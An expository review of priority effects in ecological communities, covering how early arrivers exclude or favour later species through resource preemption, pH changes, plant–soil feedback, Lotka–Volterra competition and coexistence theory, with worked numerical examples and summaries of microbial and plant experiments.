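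Acidity affects many other bacteria. *Systematic profiling of growth interactions in human gut microbiome species* reports how well strains of gut bacteria grew in "spent" medium, in which another strain had already grown. They generally grew less when the spent medium was more acidic, with a correlation of 0.49 between its pH and the change in growth relative to fresh medium. Spent medium also contains fewer nutrients, so poor growth in it could reflect preemption. But the results were similar when the researchers adjusted the pH of rich medium, where nutrients were not in short supply. In the Actinomycetota, a large group of bacteria, however, the correlation was weak or negative.

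Most microbes in nature live in clusters, not in the uniform conditions of a shaken laboratory culture. Bäcker and colleagues put the effective range of interactions between soil bacteria at about 20 micrometres, a small fraction of the width of a soil crumb. Where bacteria compete through acidity, a gram of soil might therefore be split into many tiny territories, each with its own early arriver, rather than taken over by one species.

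### Changes that favour a successor

Some early-arriving species make a site suitable for species that could not have established there before them. Frederic Clements's theory of succession relied heavily on this process, with each set of plants preparing the ground for the next.

Ratzke and Gore reproduced it with *L. plantarum* and *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can grow in alkaline conditions but strongly acidifies its medium. At a starting pH of 10.2, *L. plantarum* died when it was alone. With *Serratia* present, the pH fell and *L. plantarum* survived. When the researchers added buffer or removed nutrients, *Serratia* still survived but lowered the pH only moderately, and *L. plantarum* died. *Serratia* therefore had to lower the pH substantially, not merely be present, for its successor to survive.

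Arrival order affects such a pair differently from a pair in which one species excludes the other. *Serratia* can colonise the alkaline medium first, but *L. plantarum* cannot. If both species keep reaching such sites, they will establish in much the same order everywhere, and the resulting communities will be similar.

Succession on particles of chitin in the sea involves new food instead of acidity. The first bacteria to colonise chitin, the tough material of crustacean shells, release enzymes that break it into short fragments. Species that cannot digest chitin then move in and live on the fragments, and further species feed on their waste. Bäcker and colleagues report that the original chitin degraders later start to disappear from the particles, presumably because the newcomers compete with them for space and nutrients. Chance still plays a part at the beginning, since many species can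 degrade chitin and a single cell often founds the first population.

### Changes that harm the modifier

A species can also make a site unfit for itself. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018, *Ecological suicide in microbes*) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1 percent glucose. The population grew at first, but acids from its metabolism lowered the pH from neutral to about 4. The cells then began to die, and after 24 hours the researchers found none alive. They called this rapid self-inflicted extinction "ecological suicide".

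Adding buffer confirmed that the change in pH was responsible. A little more buffer slowed the deaths, and a tenfold increase prevented them. At an intermediate level, dense starting populations died and sparse ones survived, because sparse populations produced less acid. Slowing growth with less glucose or a moderate dose of antibiotic, alcohol or salt could therefore save the bacteria. Large numbers were fatal to these bacteria, whereas they protect an early arriver that improves its own conditions.

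The damage can extend to other species. *Pseudomonas veronii* grows best in acid conditions but makes its medium alkaline. When Ratzke and Gore grew it with *L. plantarum* in weakly buffered medium, both species died. With more buffer, *P. veronii* survived and outcompeted *L. plantarum*. When *P. veronii* was paired with *Serratia*, the acid from *Serratia* offset the ammonia from *P. veronii*, and both species persisted in a medium where *P. veronii* alone would have died out.

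Another species may still colonize a site that its first occupant has poisoned for itself. The alkaline medium that kills *P. veronii* and *L. plantarum* would suit a species like *C. ammoniagenes*, if it arrived before the pH returned to normal. Whether any species benefits from such a change therefore depends on which others can reach the site.

Ratzke and colleagues also estimated how common self-harm is. They took 21 of the strongest pH-changers among the 119 soil strains and compared their growth in weakly and strongly buffered medium:

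| Effect of the strain's own pH change | Number of strains |
|---|---|
| Died with little buffer, grew with more | 5 |
| Grew more slowly with little buffer | 4 |
| Grew about equally well in both | 11 |
| Grew better with little buffer | 1 |

Only one of the 21 strains clearly benefited from the pH change it made, while nine suffered. These proportions may not hold in soil, because the strains were chosen for their strong effects and tested in a single rich medium. Even a strain that gains nothing from its acid can exclude a latecomer that the acid harms, so more than one of the 21 may be able to keep competitors out by changing the pH.

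### Plant–soil feedback

Plants change the community of microbes in the soil around their roots, and those microbes affect how well plants grow. Some cause disease, while others help, such as mycorrhizal fungi, which supply nutrients in exchange for sugars. Plant species differ in which microbes they encourage and how they respond to them, so a resident plant can make it easier or harder for a newcomer to grow. Ecologists call this plant–soil feedback.

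James Bever and colleagues published the standard model in 1997. To apply it, researchers first grow two species, A and B, in separate pots so that each conditions its soil. They then grow new plants of both species in both soils and compare the four results. Bever's interaction coefficient is

I = (A in A's soil) − (A in B's soil) − (B in A's soil) + (B in B's soil).

If the four growth rates are 10, 6, 5 and 9 percent per week, I is 10 − 6 − 5 + 9 = 8. The sum is positive because each plant grows faster in its own soil than in the other's. In either soil, a newcomer of the other species grows more slowly than the resident, so its share of the community falls and the resident keeps the ground it has conditioned. Species A grows at 6 percent in B's soil, where B grows at 9, and species B grows at 5 percent in A's soil, where A grows at 10.

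If the growth rates are 6, 10, 9 and 5, the sum is 6 − 10 − 9 + 5 = −8. Each plant now does better in the other's soil. When either species becomes common, its soil spreads and favours the other, so the two replace one another repeatedly and neither excludes the other. This can happen when each plant builds up diseases that harm its own species most.

Kandlikar's *Quantifying soil microbial effects on plant species coexistence* shows that predicting the outcome requires checking both the sign of the sum and whether each species can increase in soil that the other has conditioned. In the table below, each species' growth in its own soil determines whether the other can invade.

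| A in A's soil | A in B's soil | B in A's soil | B in B's soil | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 9 | +8 | Whichever species is established keeps the other out |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | +3 | A wins from any start |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 5 | −8 | The two replace one another |
| 6 | 8 | 12 | 9 | −5 | B wins from any start |

In the second row, A grows at 6 percent in B's soil while B grows at only 4 percent there, so A can invade even though the sum is positive. A positive sum rules out coexistence in this model, but it produces a priority effect only if neither plant has too large an overall advantage. Kandlikar ran 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen microbial effects, and the plants coexisted in only about half of those with a negative sum. Because the random draw was symmetric, a positive sum should also give a priority effect about half the time.

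Experimenters usually weigh plants instead of measuring population growth, and they should take logarithms of the weights before combining them. If plants grow exponentially, the logarithm of final weight reflects their growth rate. Some published studies omit this step, which can change the sign of the result. Suppose species A weighs 20 grams in its own soil and 16 in B's, while species B weighs 3 grams in A's soil and 1 in its own. The raw weights give 20 − 16 − 3 + 1 = +2. Their natural logarithms give about −0.9, because B weighs only a third as much in its own soil as in A's, a larger proportional difference than A's gain of a quarter.

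Pot experiments have found both positive and negative feedback, but more often negative. Negative feedback is strongest between distantly related plants, between plants that associate with similar mycorrhizal fungi, and in soils to which the plants are native, according to a 2019 synthesis by Crawford and colleagues that Kandlikar cites. But the sign of the feedback isn't enough to establish how often soil effects determine which plant persists. A 2022 synthesis by Yan and colleagues found that microbes usually give one plant an overall advantage large enough to outweigh the feedback. If the plants were otherwise equal, one species would usually be predicted to win whatever its starting share, and coexistence and priority effects would both be less common.

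How fast each plant conditions the soil does not change these long-run predictions in Bever's model, but it does affect how long a species stays at low numbers. When the sum is negative and the speeds are very unequal, one plant can dominate for so long that the other dies out by chance before the soil comes to favour it. The model also leaves out direct competition between plants for light and nutrients, which could reinforce an early arriver's advantage in the soil or cancel it.

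### Closely related strains of *E. coli*

Even organisms that differ by a single mutation can change a shared environment enough to affect each other. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* examines five beneficial mutations common in the early generations of a long-running experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The researchers put these mutations into the ancestral strain, singly and in pairs. They then competed mutants against the ancestor, and double mutants against single mutants, at starting shares of about 1, 20, 80 and 99 percent. Each competition ran for two daily cycles in a medium with glucose as the main food.

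Fitness depended on frequency in 27 of the 30 competitions involving double mutants, but in only three of the five between a single mutant and the ancestor. In most cases, mutants had a smaller advantage when they were more common, which works against a priority effect.

Much of the pattern comes from how quickly the glucose runs out. Suppose the ancestor grows at 1.0 per hour, the mutant grows at 1.1, and there is enough glucose for the majority strain to multiply a hundredfold. If the ancestor is in the majority, growth lasts ln(100)/1.0, or about 4.6 hours, and the natural log of the mutant-to-ancestor ratio rises by 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46. If the mutant is in the majority, the glucose runs out after about 4.2 hours, and the rise is only 0.42. The effect involves consumption, so it belongs with preemption, although the paper uses the term "niche construction".

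When the researchers sampled the cultures about once an hour, the strains' relative growth depended on frequency long before the glucose ran low, so glucose depletion was not the whole explanation. Between roughly three and six hours, mutants had a larger advantage when they were in the majority, the opposite of the overall pattern. For the single mutants with no net frequency dependence, these shifts cancelled out over the day. The strains were evidently changing the medium in different ways, but the researchers did not identify the substances involved.

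Depletion of one shared resource can shrink a faster-growing strain's advantage but cannot turn it into a disadvantage. In at least two pairs, the advantage did change sign, so some other interaction must have been involved. Each strain in these pairs gained when it was rare, which meant they could coexist. Two other competitions showed positive frequency dependence, which can protect an early arriver. But it would keep a newcomer out only if the rare strain lost ground, and the paper reports no such reversal in either competition.

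## When early arrival leads to lasting exclusion

Arrival order permanently decides the outcome only if neither species can increase from low numbers where the other is established. The Lotka-Volterra competition equations give the conditions for this mutual non-invasibility.

### Limiting the other species more than one's own

Let N1 and N2 be the densities of two species. In the Lotka–Volterra model, their growth rates per head are

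r1(1 − a11N1 − a12N2) for species 1, and

r2(1 − a21N1 − a22N2) for species 2.

Each r is a species' growth rate at an empty site. Each a is a competition coefficient, the fraction of that rate lost per unit of density. The first digit refers to the species that loses growth, and the second to the species that causes the loss. For example, a12 is the effect of species 2 on species 1, while a11 and a22 measure how strongly each species limits itself.

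On its own, species 2 grows until a22N2 equals 1, which gives a density of 1/a22. If a few individuals of species 1 arrive then, they grow at r1(1 − a12/a22). This is negative when a12 is greater than a22, meaning that species 2 limits species 1 more than it limits itself. By the same reasoning, species 2 fails to invade species 1 when a21 is greater than a11. Each species can therefore keep the other out only if it limits the other more than itself. Ramesh and Hall (2025), in *On the Cause and Consequences of Coinfection*, apply this rule to parasites that compete inside one host. When both parasites meet the condition, only one of them ends up infecting the host, and their initial densities determine which.

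Suppose both species have r = 1 per week and a self-limitation of 1, so each reaches a density of 1 when alone. Let a12 be 1.5 and a21 be 1.2. When species 1 is rare and species 2 is established, species 1 grows at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per week. In the reverse case, species 2 grows at 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 per week. Both rates are negative, so neither species can invade once the other is established.

The two species can balance only where both growth rates are zero:

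N1 + 1.5N2 = 1 and 1.2N1 + N2 = 1,

which gives N1 = 0.625 and N2 = 0.25. This balance is unstable. Subtracting the growth rate of species 2 from that of species 1 leaves 0.2N1 − 0.5N2, which is positive only when N1 is more than 2.5 times N2. Above that ratio, species 1 gains on species 2 and keeps gaining until species 2 is gone. Below it, species 2 takes over. If the two arrive together in equal numbers, species 2 wins, so species 1 needs a lead of more than 2.5 to 1 to hold the site. The dividing line is this simple only because the two growth rates are equal. With unequal rates it is a curve through the same balance point.

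### Niche overlap and fitness difference

Ke and Letten (2018), in *Coexistence theory and the frequency-dependence of priority effects*, express these conditions in two quantities defined by the ecologist Peter Chesson. Niche overlap compares competition between the species with competition within them:

ρ = √(a12a21/(a11a22)).

The fitness ratio measures the fitness difference, the advantage that one species has whichever arrived first:

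f2/f1 = √(a11a12/(a22a21)).

Multiplying ρ by the fitness ratio gives a12/a22, and dividing ρ by the fitness ratio gives a21/a11. Both results must exceed 1 for mutual non-invasibility, so the fitness ratio must lie between 1/ρ and ρ, which is possible only if ρ is greater than 1. The word "overlap" is misleading here because an overlap cannot exceed 100 percent. A ρ of 1 means that members of the other species do as much harm, on average, as members of one's own, and a higher value means they do more.

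In the following examples, self-limitation is 1 throughout.

| a12 | a21 | Niche overlap ρ | Fitness ratio f2/f1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.34 | 1.12 | Whichever species is established keeps the other out |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.16 | 1.29 | Species 2 wins from any start |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.10 | The two coexist |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither gains on the other |

With competition coefficients of 1.5 and 0.9, niche overlap is above 1, but species 2 is too strong overall for arrival order to matter. Similarly, a positive plant–soil coefficient does not guarantee that arrival order matters, because one species can have a large enough overall advantage to win either way.

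Ke and Letten compare two examples that differ only in how strongly each species limits itself. In both, species 2 has an effect of 0.96 on species 1, and species 1 has an effect of 0.8 on species 2. In their simulations, the species that starts out more abundant wins if each species limits itself by 0.64, but the two coexist if each limits itself by 1.4. The fitness ratio is about 1.10 in both cases, while overlap falls from 1.37 to 0.63. The strength of competition between species is therefore not enough on its own to predict whether arrival order will matter.

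In *A framework for priority effects*, Fukami, Mordecai and Ostling (2016) sort the causes of priority effects by how they change niche overlap and fitness differences. Destabilising mechanisms favour whichever species is more common, which raises niche overlap above 1. Equalising mechanisms reduce the fitness difference, so less destabilisation is needed for a priority effect. Grainger et al. used the same prediction from coexistence theory in their invasion tests on nectar yeasts. The model in *Character displacement or priority effects*, in which the competitors also evolve, produced alternative stable states under matching conditions, when competition between the species was strong and their maximum fecundities were almost equal.

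Fukami and colleagues use the framework to interpret an experiment by Sarneel and colleagues on riverside plants, in which priority effects were stronger in dry soil than in wet soil. One possible reason is that all the species perform about equally badly in dry soil, while some have a large advantage in wet soil. Arrival order could then matter in dry soil even if the established plants gained little from being common. This explanation was proposed after the experiment, and testing it would require separate estimates of niche overlap and fitness difference in each soil.

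They also expect alternative communities to be hardest to dislodge when destabilising and equalising mechanisms are both strong. In the worked example, species 1 loses an occupied site if a disturbance lifts species 2 above 29 percent of the individuals. If both cross-effects were 1.35 instead, species 2 would need more than half. Weak destabilisation also leaves a community vulnerable. With cross-effects of 1.05 and 1.02, species 1 still has to outnumber species 2 by 2.5 to 1 to keep the site, but a rare newcomer declines by only 2 to 5 percent a week, so repeated arrivals have a better chance of building up the numbers needed to take over.

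### Why preempting one resource only delays replacement

Fukami's 2015 review associates niche preemption with transient differences between communities, and niche modification with lasting ones. The argument about preemption has four steps:

1. An early arriver can preempt only what the latecomer also needs, so preemption is strongest between species with similar requirements.
2. Similar species tend to be nearly equal competitors, so neither displaces the other quickly.
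3. Similarity gives no advantage to the species that is already there, because its own members suffer from the shortage as much as the newcomers do.
4. Preemption alone therefore delays the better competitor without stopping it, and the sites eventually converge.

For a single resource in steady supply, the Lotka–Volterra coefficients bear this out. The effect of one species on another is then the product of the first species' impact, the amount of resource each individual removes, and the second species' sensitivity to losing it. Suppose each individual of species 1 removes 2 units and each individual of species 2 removes 1, while a missing unit costs species 1 a fraction 0.3 of its growth and species 2 a fraction 0.4. The coefficients are

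a11 = 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, a21 = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, a12 = 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, a22 = 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Species 1 can invade because a12/a22 is 0.75, and species 2 cannot because a21/a11 is 1.33. The product of these ratios is 1 for any impacts and sensitivities, because each one appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The ratios can therefore never both exceed 1. Niche overlap on one resource is always 1, so the slightest fitness difference decides the winner, which is another form of the R* rule.

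Replacement can still take centuries when the two species are nearly equal, as with the grass that outgrew a herb by 1 percent per generation. If they are exactly equal, only chance changes their shares.

Preemption between similar species still contributes to lasting exclusion. Fukami and colleagues class it as an equalising mechanism, which reduces the destabilisation needed from other processes. If the fitness ratio is between 0.98 and 1.02, an overlap of just over 1.02 is enough for mutual non-invasibility, and a slight change in soil microbes or shortage of mates might produce that much overlap.

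The reasoning about a single resource also depends on the resource settling at a steady level. Ke and Letten simulated two species that live on one self-renewing resource and whose growth responds to it along differently shaped curves, with one species growing poorly when the resource is very plentiful. Each species did better the more common it was. This can happen when the resource fluctuates and each species, once resident, causes fluctuations that favor it over its competitor. An early arrival can then permanently exclude a latecomer by depleting a single resource, but only if the two species differ in a rather particular way.

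### Two essential resources

The argument is weaker when there is a second resource. Some resources can replace each other, as two sugars can. Others are essential, as carbon and nitrogen are for microbes, so a shortage of one limits growth however much there is of the other. David Tilman's 1982 theory describes how two species compete for two essential resources.

Suppose species X needs a carbon level of at least 1 and a nitrogen level of at least 2 to maintain itself, while species Y needs at least 2 of carbon and 1 of nitrogen. Each unit of X uses 2 units of carbon and 1 of nitrogen, and each unit of Y uses 1 of carbon and 2 of nitrogen. Fresh medium with 10 units each of carbon and nitrogen flows steadily through the site.

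If X arrives first, it grows to 4.5 units and stops when carbon has fallen to 1. Nitrogen is still plentiful at 5.5, but Y dies out because it needs twice as much carbon as remains. If Y arrives first, nitrogen falls to 1 while carbon stays at 5.5, and X dies out for lack of nitrogen. Each species excludes the other only by depleting a resource, without releasing a toxin or changing any other condition of the site.

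The result depends on which resource each species uses most. If X instead used 1 unit of carbon and 2 of nitrogen, it would stop growing when nitrogen reached 2, leaving 6 units of carbon. Y can grow at those levels, so it would invade. If Y's use were reversed as well, the two would coexist. Mutual exclusion requires each species to draw down mainly the resource that limits its rival, while coexistence requires each to draw down mainly the resource that limits itself.

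X and Y need the same two resources, so each can preempt what the other needs. But by depleting them, an established population of X limits Y more than it limits additional individuals of X. This gives the incumbent an advantage, contrary to one step in Fukami's argument. The argument does hold when the species have similar requirements and perform about equally well, which Fukami and colleagues later called symmetric niche preemption.

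*Multistability and regime shifts in microbial communities explained by competition* (Dubinkina, Fridman and colleagues, 2019) extended Tilman's case to communities living on several sources of carbon and several of nitrogen. Each microbe in the model uses one source of each, and the scarcer one sets its growth rate. In the smallest version, with two sources of each kind and four species, one pair of species kept out another pair, but the excluded pair could hold the same site if it arrived first.

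Dubinkina and colleagues trace exclusion between two species to a trade-off between growth rate and yield. A species that grows faster than its rival on scarce carbon but produces fewer cells from each unit of carbon uses more of the resource on which its rival is weak, as X does. This trade-off is common among microbes. In plants, the better competitor for a resource tends to use it more efficiently, so the researchers expect this kind of exclusion to be rarer in plants.

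This kind of exclusion also requires the two resources to be in balance. If fresh medium in the example contained 40 units of nitrogen instead of 10, Y would run short of carbon first and leave 2 units of it, which is enough for X. X would then win regardless of which species arrived first. Dubinkina and colleagues tested a million random combinations of nutrient supply in a model with 36 species. Most had a single stable community, though a few had as many as five. Where the overall supply of carbon and nitrogen matched the species' average needs, about 15 percent of combinations had more than one stable community.

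No combination had more than one stable community if all the species used carbon and nitrogen in the same proportion. The team used published measurements of how much this proportion varies to estimate that alternative communities would occur in about 1 percent of supply conditions for gut bacteria, 3 percent for marine phytoplankton and 10 percent for microbes in grassland leaf litter. These figures are rough because they come from a four-species model with randomly drawn nutrient supplies, and no one varied arrival order in the actual communities. They suggest that depletion can cause lasting exclusion, but only under fairly special conditions.

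Resources that can replace each other give a similar result. In an example from Ke and Letten, each species gains twice as much from one resource as from the other but consumes about 30 percent more of the one that benefits its competitor more. Their formulas give an overlap of 1.09, so arrival order decides the winner only if the fitness ratio is between 0.92 and 1.09. The ratio changes with the supply of the two resources. Species 1 always wins at a supply where the ratio is 0.85, but at another supply, where it is 1.01, whichever species is established keeps the other out.

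### Annual and perennial plants

Preemption of space can also exclude latecomers permanently when the species have different life cycles. DeMalach, Shnerb and Fukami (2021), in *Alternative states in plant communities driven by a life-history tradeoff*, modelled an annual and a perennial plant on 10,000 patches, each with room for one adult. Annuals die every year. Adult perennials survive each year with a probability of 0.8 to 0.99, and no seedling can displace them. In open patches, however, annual seedlings compete better than perennial ones.

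Each species can therefore resist the other, but in a different way. Annual seeds find few open patches among established perennials. Perennial seeds find open patches among annuals every year, but lose them to annual seedlings. The model does not include changes to the soil or any other condition.

In the model, these two obstacles lead to mutual exclusion only if both species also produce few viable seeds. If each annual produces 3 seeds and annuals hold 10 percent of the patches, an average patch receives 0.3 annual seeds. Because seeds fall at random, about 74 percent of patches receive none, and the annual's stronger seedlings give it no advantage there. When annuals hold 90 percent of the patches, only 7 percent receive none. Annuals therefore benefit more from their competitive advantage as they become more common. If each plant produces 300 seeds, almost every patch receives at least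 one even when annuals are scarce, and the effect disappears.

DeMalach and colleagues confirmed this with a simplified version of the model. When every patch received exactly the average number of seeds, annuals took over from any starting share. When seeds fell at random, annuals died out if their starting share was below 45 percent and took over if it was above. This randomness does not average out in a large meadow, because it acts within each patch.

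The team ran the full model across a wide range of plant traits, starting with annuals in either 10 percent or 90 percent of the patches. They counted a priority effect when the initially more common species was still in the majority. About 37 percent of trait combinations showed a priority effect after 30 years, 16 percent after 100 years and 8 percent once the communities had settled, so roughly four-fifths of the priority effects present at 30 years were transient. These percentages depend on the range of traits, and the team had no data on two of them, the competitive difference between seedlings and the ratio of the species' seed outputs.

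The conclusion depends more on another assumption, that seedlings do not displace established adults. In earlier models of similar trade-offs, seeds of the better competitor displaced adults immediately, and the species coexisted. DeMalach and colleagues cite evidence that adult plants usually resist displacement by seedlings. Low seed output may be a less realistic condition, since many herbs produce more than 1,000 seeds per plant. However, pathogens, seed-eating animals and unsuitable ground can leave only a few seeds able to establish.

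### Small numbers and direct attack

Animals that struggle to find mates when they are few can also show a strong Allee effect, meaning that they need a minimum density to persist, as *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* did. Suppose an animal's chance of mating is N/(N + 20), where N is the number of its own species present, and mating produces an average of 2 surviving offspring per parent. The threshold is 20 animals, at which each leaves an average of one offspring. Ten animals leave 2 × 10/30, or 0.67, offspring each and die out, while forty leave 1.33 each and increase.

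If a resident has depleted the food so that each parent that mates leaves only 1.25 surviving offspring, the threshold rises to 80. A group of 40, which would have grown at the empty site, now leaves 0.83 offspring each and dies out. Without the Allee effect, the newcomers would have increased by a quarter each generation, however few they were. The Allee effect therefore turns preemption that would only have slowed the newcomers into exclusion that lasts until a group of more than 80 arrives.

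Mating can favour the more common type even where food is not a factor. In the marine midge *Clunio*, strains mate at different times, so members of a rare strain have few potential mates. *Temporal niche differentiation often leads to priority effects rather than coexistence* reports that this separate timing typically makes it harder for the strains to coexist. The strain that is common at the start of a season increases over the season's generations, and the paper's model predicts that only one strain will remain after several years. Microbes have a version of the Allee effect when cells grow better together, and *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* treats this as a general cause of alternative stable states.

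Allee effects also complicate the invasion test. *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (2022) points out that a species with a strong Allee effect cannot increase from low numbers, even without competitors, yet can persist indefinitely. Its failure to invade therefore does not prove that a resident is keeping it out. A researcher can check by releasing the same number of newcomers at an empty site.

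Species can also exclude each other by attack. Ramesh and Hall describe a parasite that is worse at using the host's energy but better at harming its competitor directly. It would lose if the two competed only for energy, but it can win if it starts at a high enough density. Strictly speaking, this is neither preemption nor modification, because the parasite doesn't harm its competitor by changing a resource or a condition of the site.

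Predators and prey can exclude each other in a similar way if their roles can reverse. For example, the adults of two fish species may eat each other's young. Whichever species fills a lake first is the predator there, and the latecomer's young rarely survive. If each newcomer would leave 3 surviving young in an empty lake, but residents eat 80 percent of them, only 0.6 survive per newcomer. The newcomer population then shrinks. But newcomers also eat the residents' young. If that extra food doubled the number of young they produced, 1.2 would survive per newcomer and the species would invade. Ramesh and Hall make a similar point about parasites, which can coexist when the attacker also gains by consuming its victims. Role reversal leads to lasting exclusion only when a rare newcomer loses more by being eaten than it gains by eating.

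### When niche modification locks in

The same invasion test shows that modification, too, often fails to make an early arriver's position permanent. In the earlier example of two species on one nutrient, species A had an R* of 2 and species B an R* of 1, and A could exclude B if A's waste raised B's losses from 0.5 to 0.7 per day. The outcome depends on how much the waste raises B's losses and on how it affects A itself.

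| Effect of A's waste | Resource level A leaves | B's R* where A is established | Result when B arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | B invades |
| B's losses rise to 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 | B invades, more slowly |
| B's losses rise to 0.7 | 2 | 2.3 | B fails |
| Both species' losses rise to 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.3 | B invades |

When the waste raises B's losses to 0.6 per day, B's population takes about ten days to double instead of four. But B still increases, so the modification produces only a transient state. A can keep B out only if B's losses exceed 0.67 per day. When the waste harms both species equally, A consumes less and leaves more of the resource behind, and B invades as before. To exclude B, the modification must therefore favour A by enough to cancel B's advantage in using the resource.

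Arrival order also stops mattering if only the stronger competitor modifies the site. In the example, B wins from any starting point when neither species alters the site, so releasing a toxin that harmed A would only make B win faster. Modification makes arrival order decisive only if it lets each species keep the other out once established. B can already do this through resource use alone, so only A has to change the site.

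Many modifications fail to meet these conditions, because they prepare the site for a successor, as *Serratia* did, or harm the modifier itself.

Fukami and colleagues specify differential niche modification as the destabilising kind, and give fire as an example. Fire-adapted plants drop dry litter that helps fires spread, while fire-sensitive plants keep the ground shaded and moist, which suppresses fire. Each group changes the risk of fire in its own favour. In *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) analyse a model of savanna and forest with the same structure. In the model, saplings mature much less often once grass covers more than about 40 percent of the land, because fire can then spread across it. At some rates of tree seed dispersal, both open savanna and closed forest are stable.

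### Positive feedback

Paige and colleagues argue that all systems with alternative stable states have a positive feedback loop. To find one, they draw an arrow from each species or resource to each of the others it affects, marked plus if it increases the other and minus if it reduces it. They multiply the signs around any closed chain of arrows. If the product is positive, a small change comes back to its starting point in the same direction, possibly amplified.

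A feedback loop can be positive even if no species directly helps another. Two competitors form a positive loop because each has a negative effect on the other, and the product of two negatives is positive. When species 1 increases, it reduces species 2, which weakens the competition species 1 faces and lets it increase further.

Depletion of two essential resources creates a longer positive feedback loop. As species X grows, it depletes carbon, which reduces species Y. With less Y, more nitrogen remains, so X grows further. Niche modification can create a shorter loop, as when a bacterium that produces acid also grows better in it.

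The mathematical basis is a conjecture by René Thomas, which Christophe Soulé proved in 2003. It applies to models in which populations change continuously according to fixed equations. Apart from certain borderline cases, such a model can have more than one equilibrium only if it contains a positive feedback loop, so a model without one cannot have alternative stable states.

A positive feedback loop does not guarantee more than one stable state. Paige and colleagues compare two versions of the Lotka–Volterra model, both with a small, steady immigration of each species so that neither disappears. When each species' effect on the other is twice its effect on itself, there are two stable states. When it is half its effect on itself, there is only one, although the species still suppress each other. Even with strong competition between the species, one of the two states vanishes if immigration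 of one species becomes fast enough.

Whether the community moves away from the balance point or returns to it depends on the strength of the loop. In the worked example with cross-effects of 1.5 and 1.2, suppose species 1 rises 0.01 above the balance point. Species 2 then settles 0.012 lower, which allows species 1 to settle 0.018 higher. Each trip around the loop multiplies the change by 1.8, so the community moves further from the balance point. With cross-effects of 0.5, each trip multiplies the change by 0.25, and the community returns to balance. This multiplier is a12a21/(a11a22), the square of niche overlap. For competition over a single steady resource it is exactly 1, so the loop neither amplifies a lead nor shrinks it.

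Paige and colleagues define a loop as having at least two species or other components, yet they also mention that a single species with an Allee effect can have two stable states, presence and absence. A model of that species alone has no second component, so it has no loop by their definition. Their claim covers this case only if a species' positive effect on its own per-capita growth also counts as a loop.

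In a 1992 paper, Wilson and Agnew linked sharp boundaries between types of vegetation to "switches", positive feedbacks in which plants make a site more suitable for themselves. According to Paige and colleagues, the ecologist Peter Petraitis rejected this focus on feedback in his book on multiple stable states, along with the search for any single driving characteristic. He thought it more useful to ask how often a given characteristic occurs in systems that have alternative states.

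Part of this disagreement is about what "positive feedback" means. Petraitis may have meant a loop of positive interactions, and two competitors that exclude each other show that alternative states can arise without one. Under the sign rule, those competitors do form a positive loop, but so do any two species that reduce each other's growth, including pairs that coexist and pairs in which one species always wins. His objection therefore still has force, because finding the loop doesn't show which of these outcomes a pair will have. To predict the outcome, a researcher has to measure how strongly each species limits the other compared with itself.

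## How to tell which mechanism is at work

A latecomer may die out among established residents because they have used up the resources it needs (preemption) or because they have made the site unfit for it (modification). Population counts look the same in both cases, so a researcher needs clear definitions of the two mechanisms and an experiment that changes one possible cause while holding the others constant.

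### Drawing the line

In his 2015 review, Tadashi Fukami distinguished the two mechanisms partly by the kinds of species involved. He placed preemption within groups of species that use the same resources in similar ways, and modification mainly across groups. For example, a bacterium can make nectar too acidic for a yeast even if the two feed on different things.

Fukami conceded that this distinction depends on how an ecologist defines the groups. Clover and ryegrass belong to the same group if the ecologist sorts plants by their need for light and rooting space, but to different groups if the ecologist sorts them by where they get their nitrogen. The same suppression of ryegrass by clover would therefore fall within a group under the first scheme and across groups under the second.

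He kept the distinction because he thought it predicts which features of a community arrival order will change. Under preemption, arrival order determines which member of a group occupies a site. Members of a group play similar roles, so ecosystem function, meaning processes such as plant growth and nutrient cycling, should stay much the same. Modification can determine which groups are present, so function should change along with the list of species. For example, two meadows with different grasses might yield the same weight of hay, but a meadow would not yield the same weight as a bog that early moss had made wet and acid.

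Shade does not fit this scheme well. A tree that intercepts light makes it unavailable to the grass below, which is preemption by definition. Yet most ecologists would put trees and grasses in different groups, and a wood functions very differently from a grassland. The canopy also changes conditions by cooling the soil and slowing its drying. A researcher could separate the two effects by putting lamps under the canopy, which would restore the light while leaving the soil fairly cool and moist. Shade cloth over open ground would not separate them, because it both blocks light and cools the soil. For shade, asking whether the early arriver uses up the thing that changes works better than asking which groups the species belong to.

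Zou and Rudolf instead divide priority effects into frequency-dependent and trait-dependent ones. Frequency-dependent effects arise from positive frequency dependence, so they depend on the species' relative numbers. Trait-dependent effects arise because the time between arrivals changes the traits of the organisms that meet, as when a plant is taller than its neighbour only because it germinated earlier. This division doesn't distinguish between an early species using up a resource and changing a condition, so it doesn't help someone trying to establish a missing species decide whether to add fertiliser or lime.

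### Two bacterial strains on one root system

Rhizobia are soil bacteria that live in nodules, small swellings on the roots of legumes. Most supply the plant with nitrogen in exchange for carbon. In *Priority effects alter interaction outcomes in a legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Boyle, Simonsen and colleagues (2021) worked with the legume *Medicago lupulina* and two strains of the genus *Ensifer*, 1022, which supplies nitrogen, and T173, which forms small white nodules that supply none.

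The team gave seedlings in pots of sand one strain, the other, or a liquid without bacteria. Two weeks later, each seedling received a second dose of one of the three, for a total of nine combinations with 30 plants in each. The pots stood in a field in Ontario until harvest, about a month after the second dose. Nodules that fix nitrogen are pink, so the researchers could tell by colour which strain had formed most of the nodules.

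When 1022 came first and T173 second, 83.0 percent of the nodules were effective, compared with 57.6 percent in the reverse order. The total number of nodules did not differ clearly between the two orders. Plants that received 1022 first also grew larger, and fewer of them died (5 of 30, compared with 12 of 30 that received T173 first).

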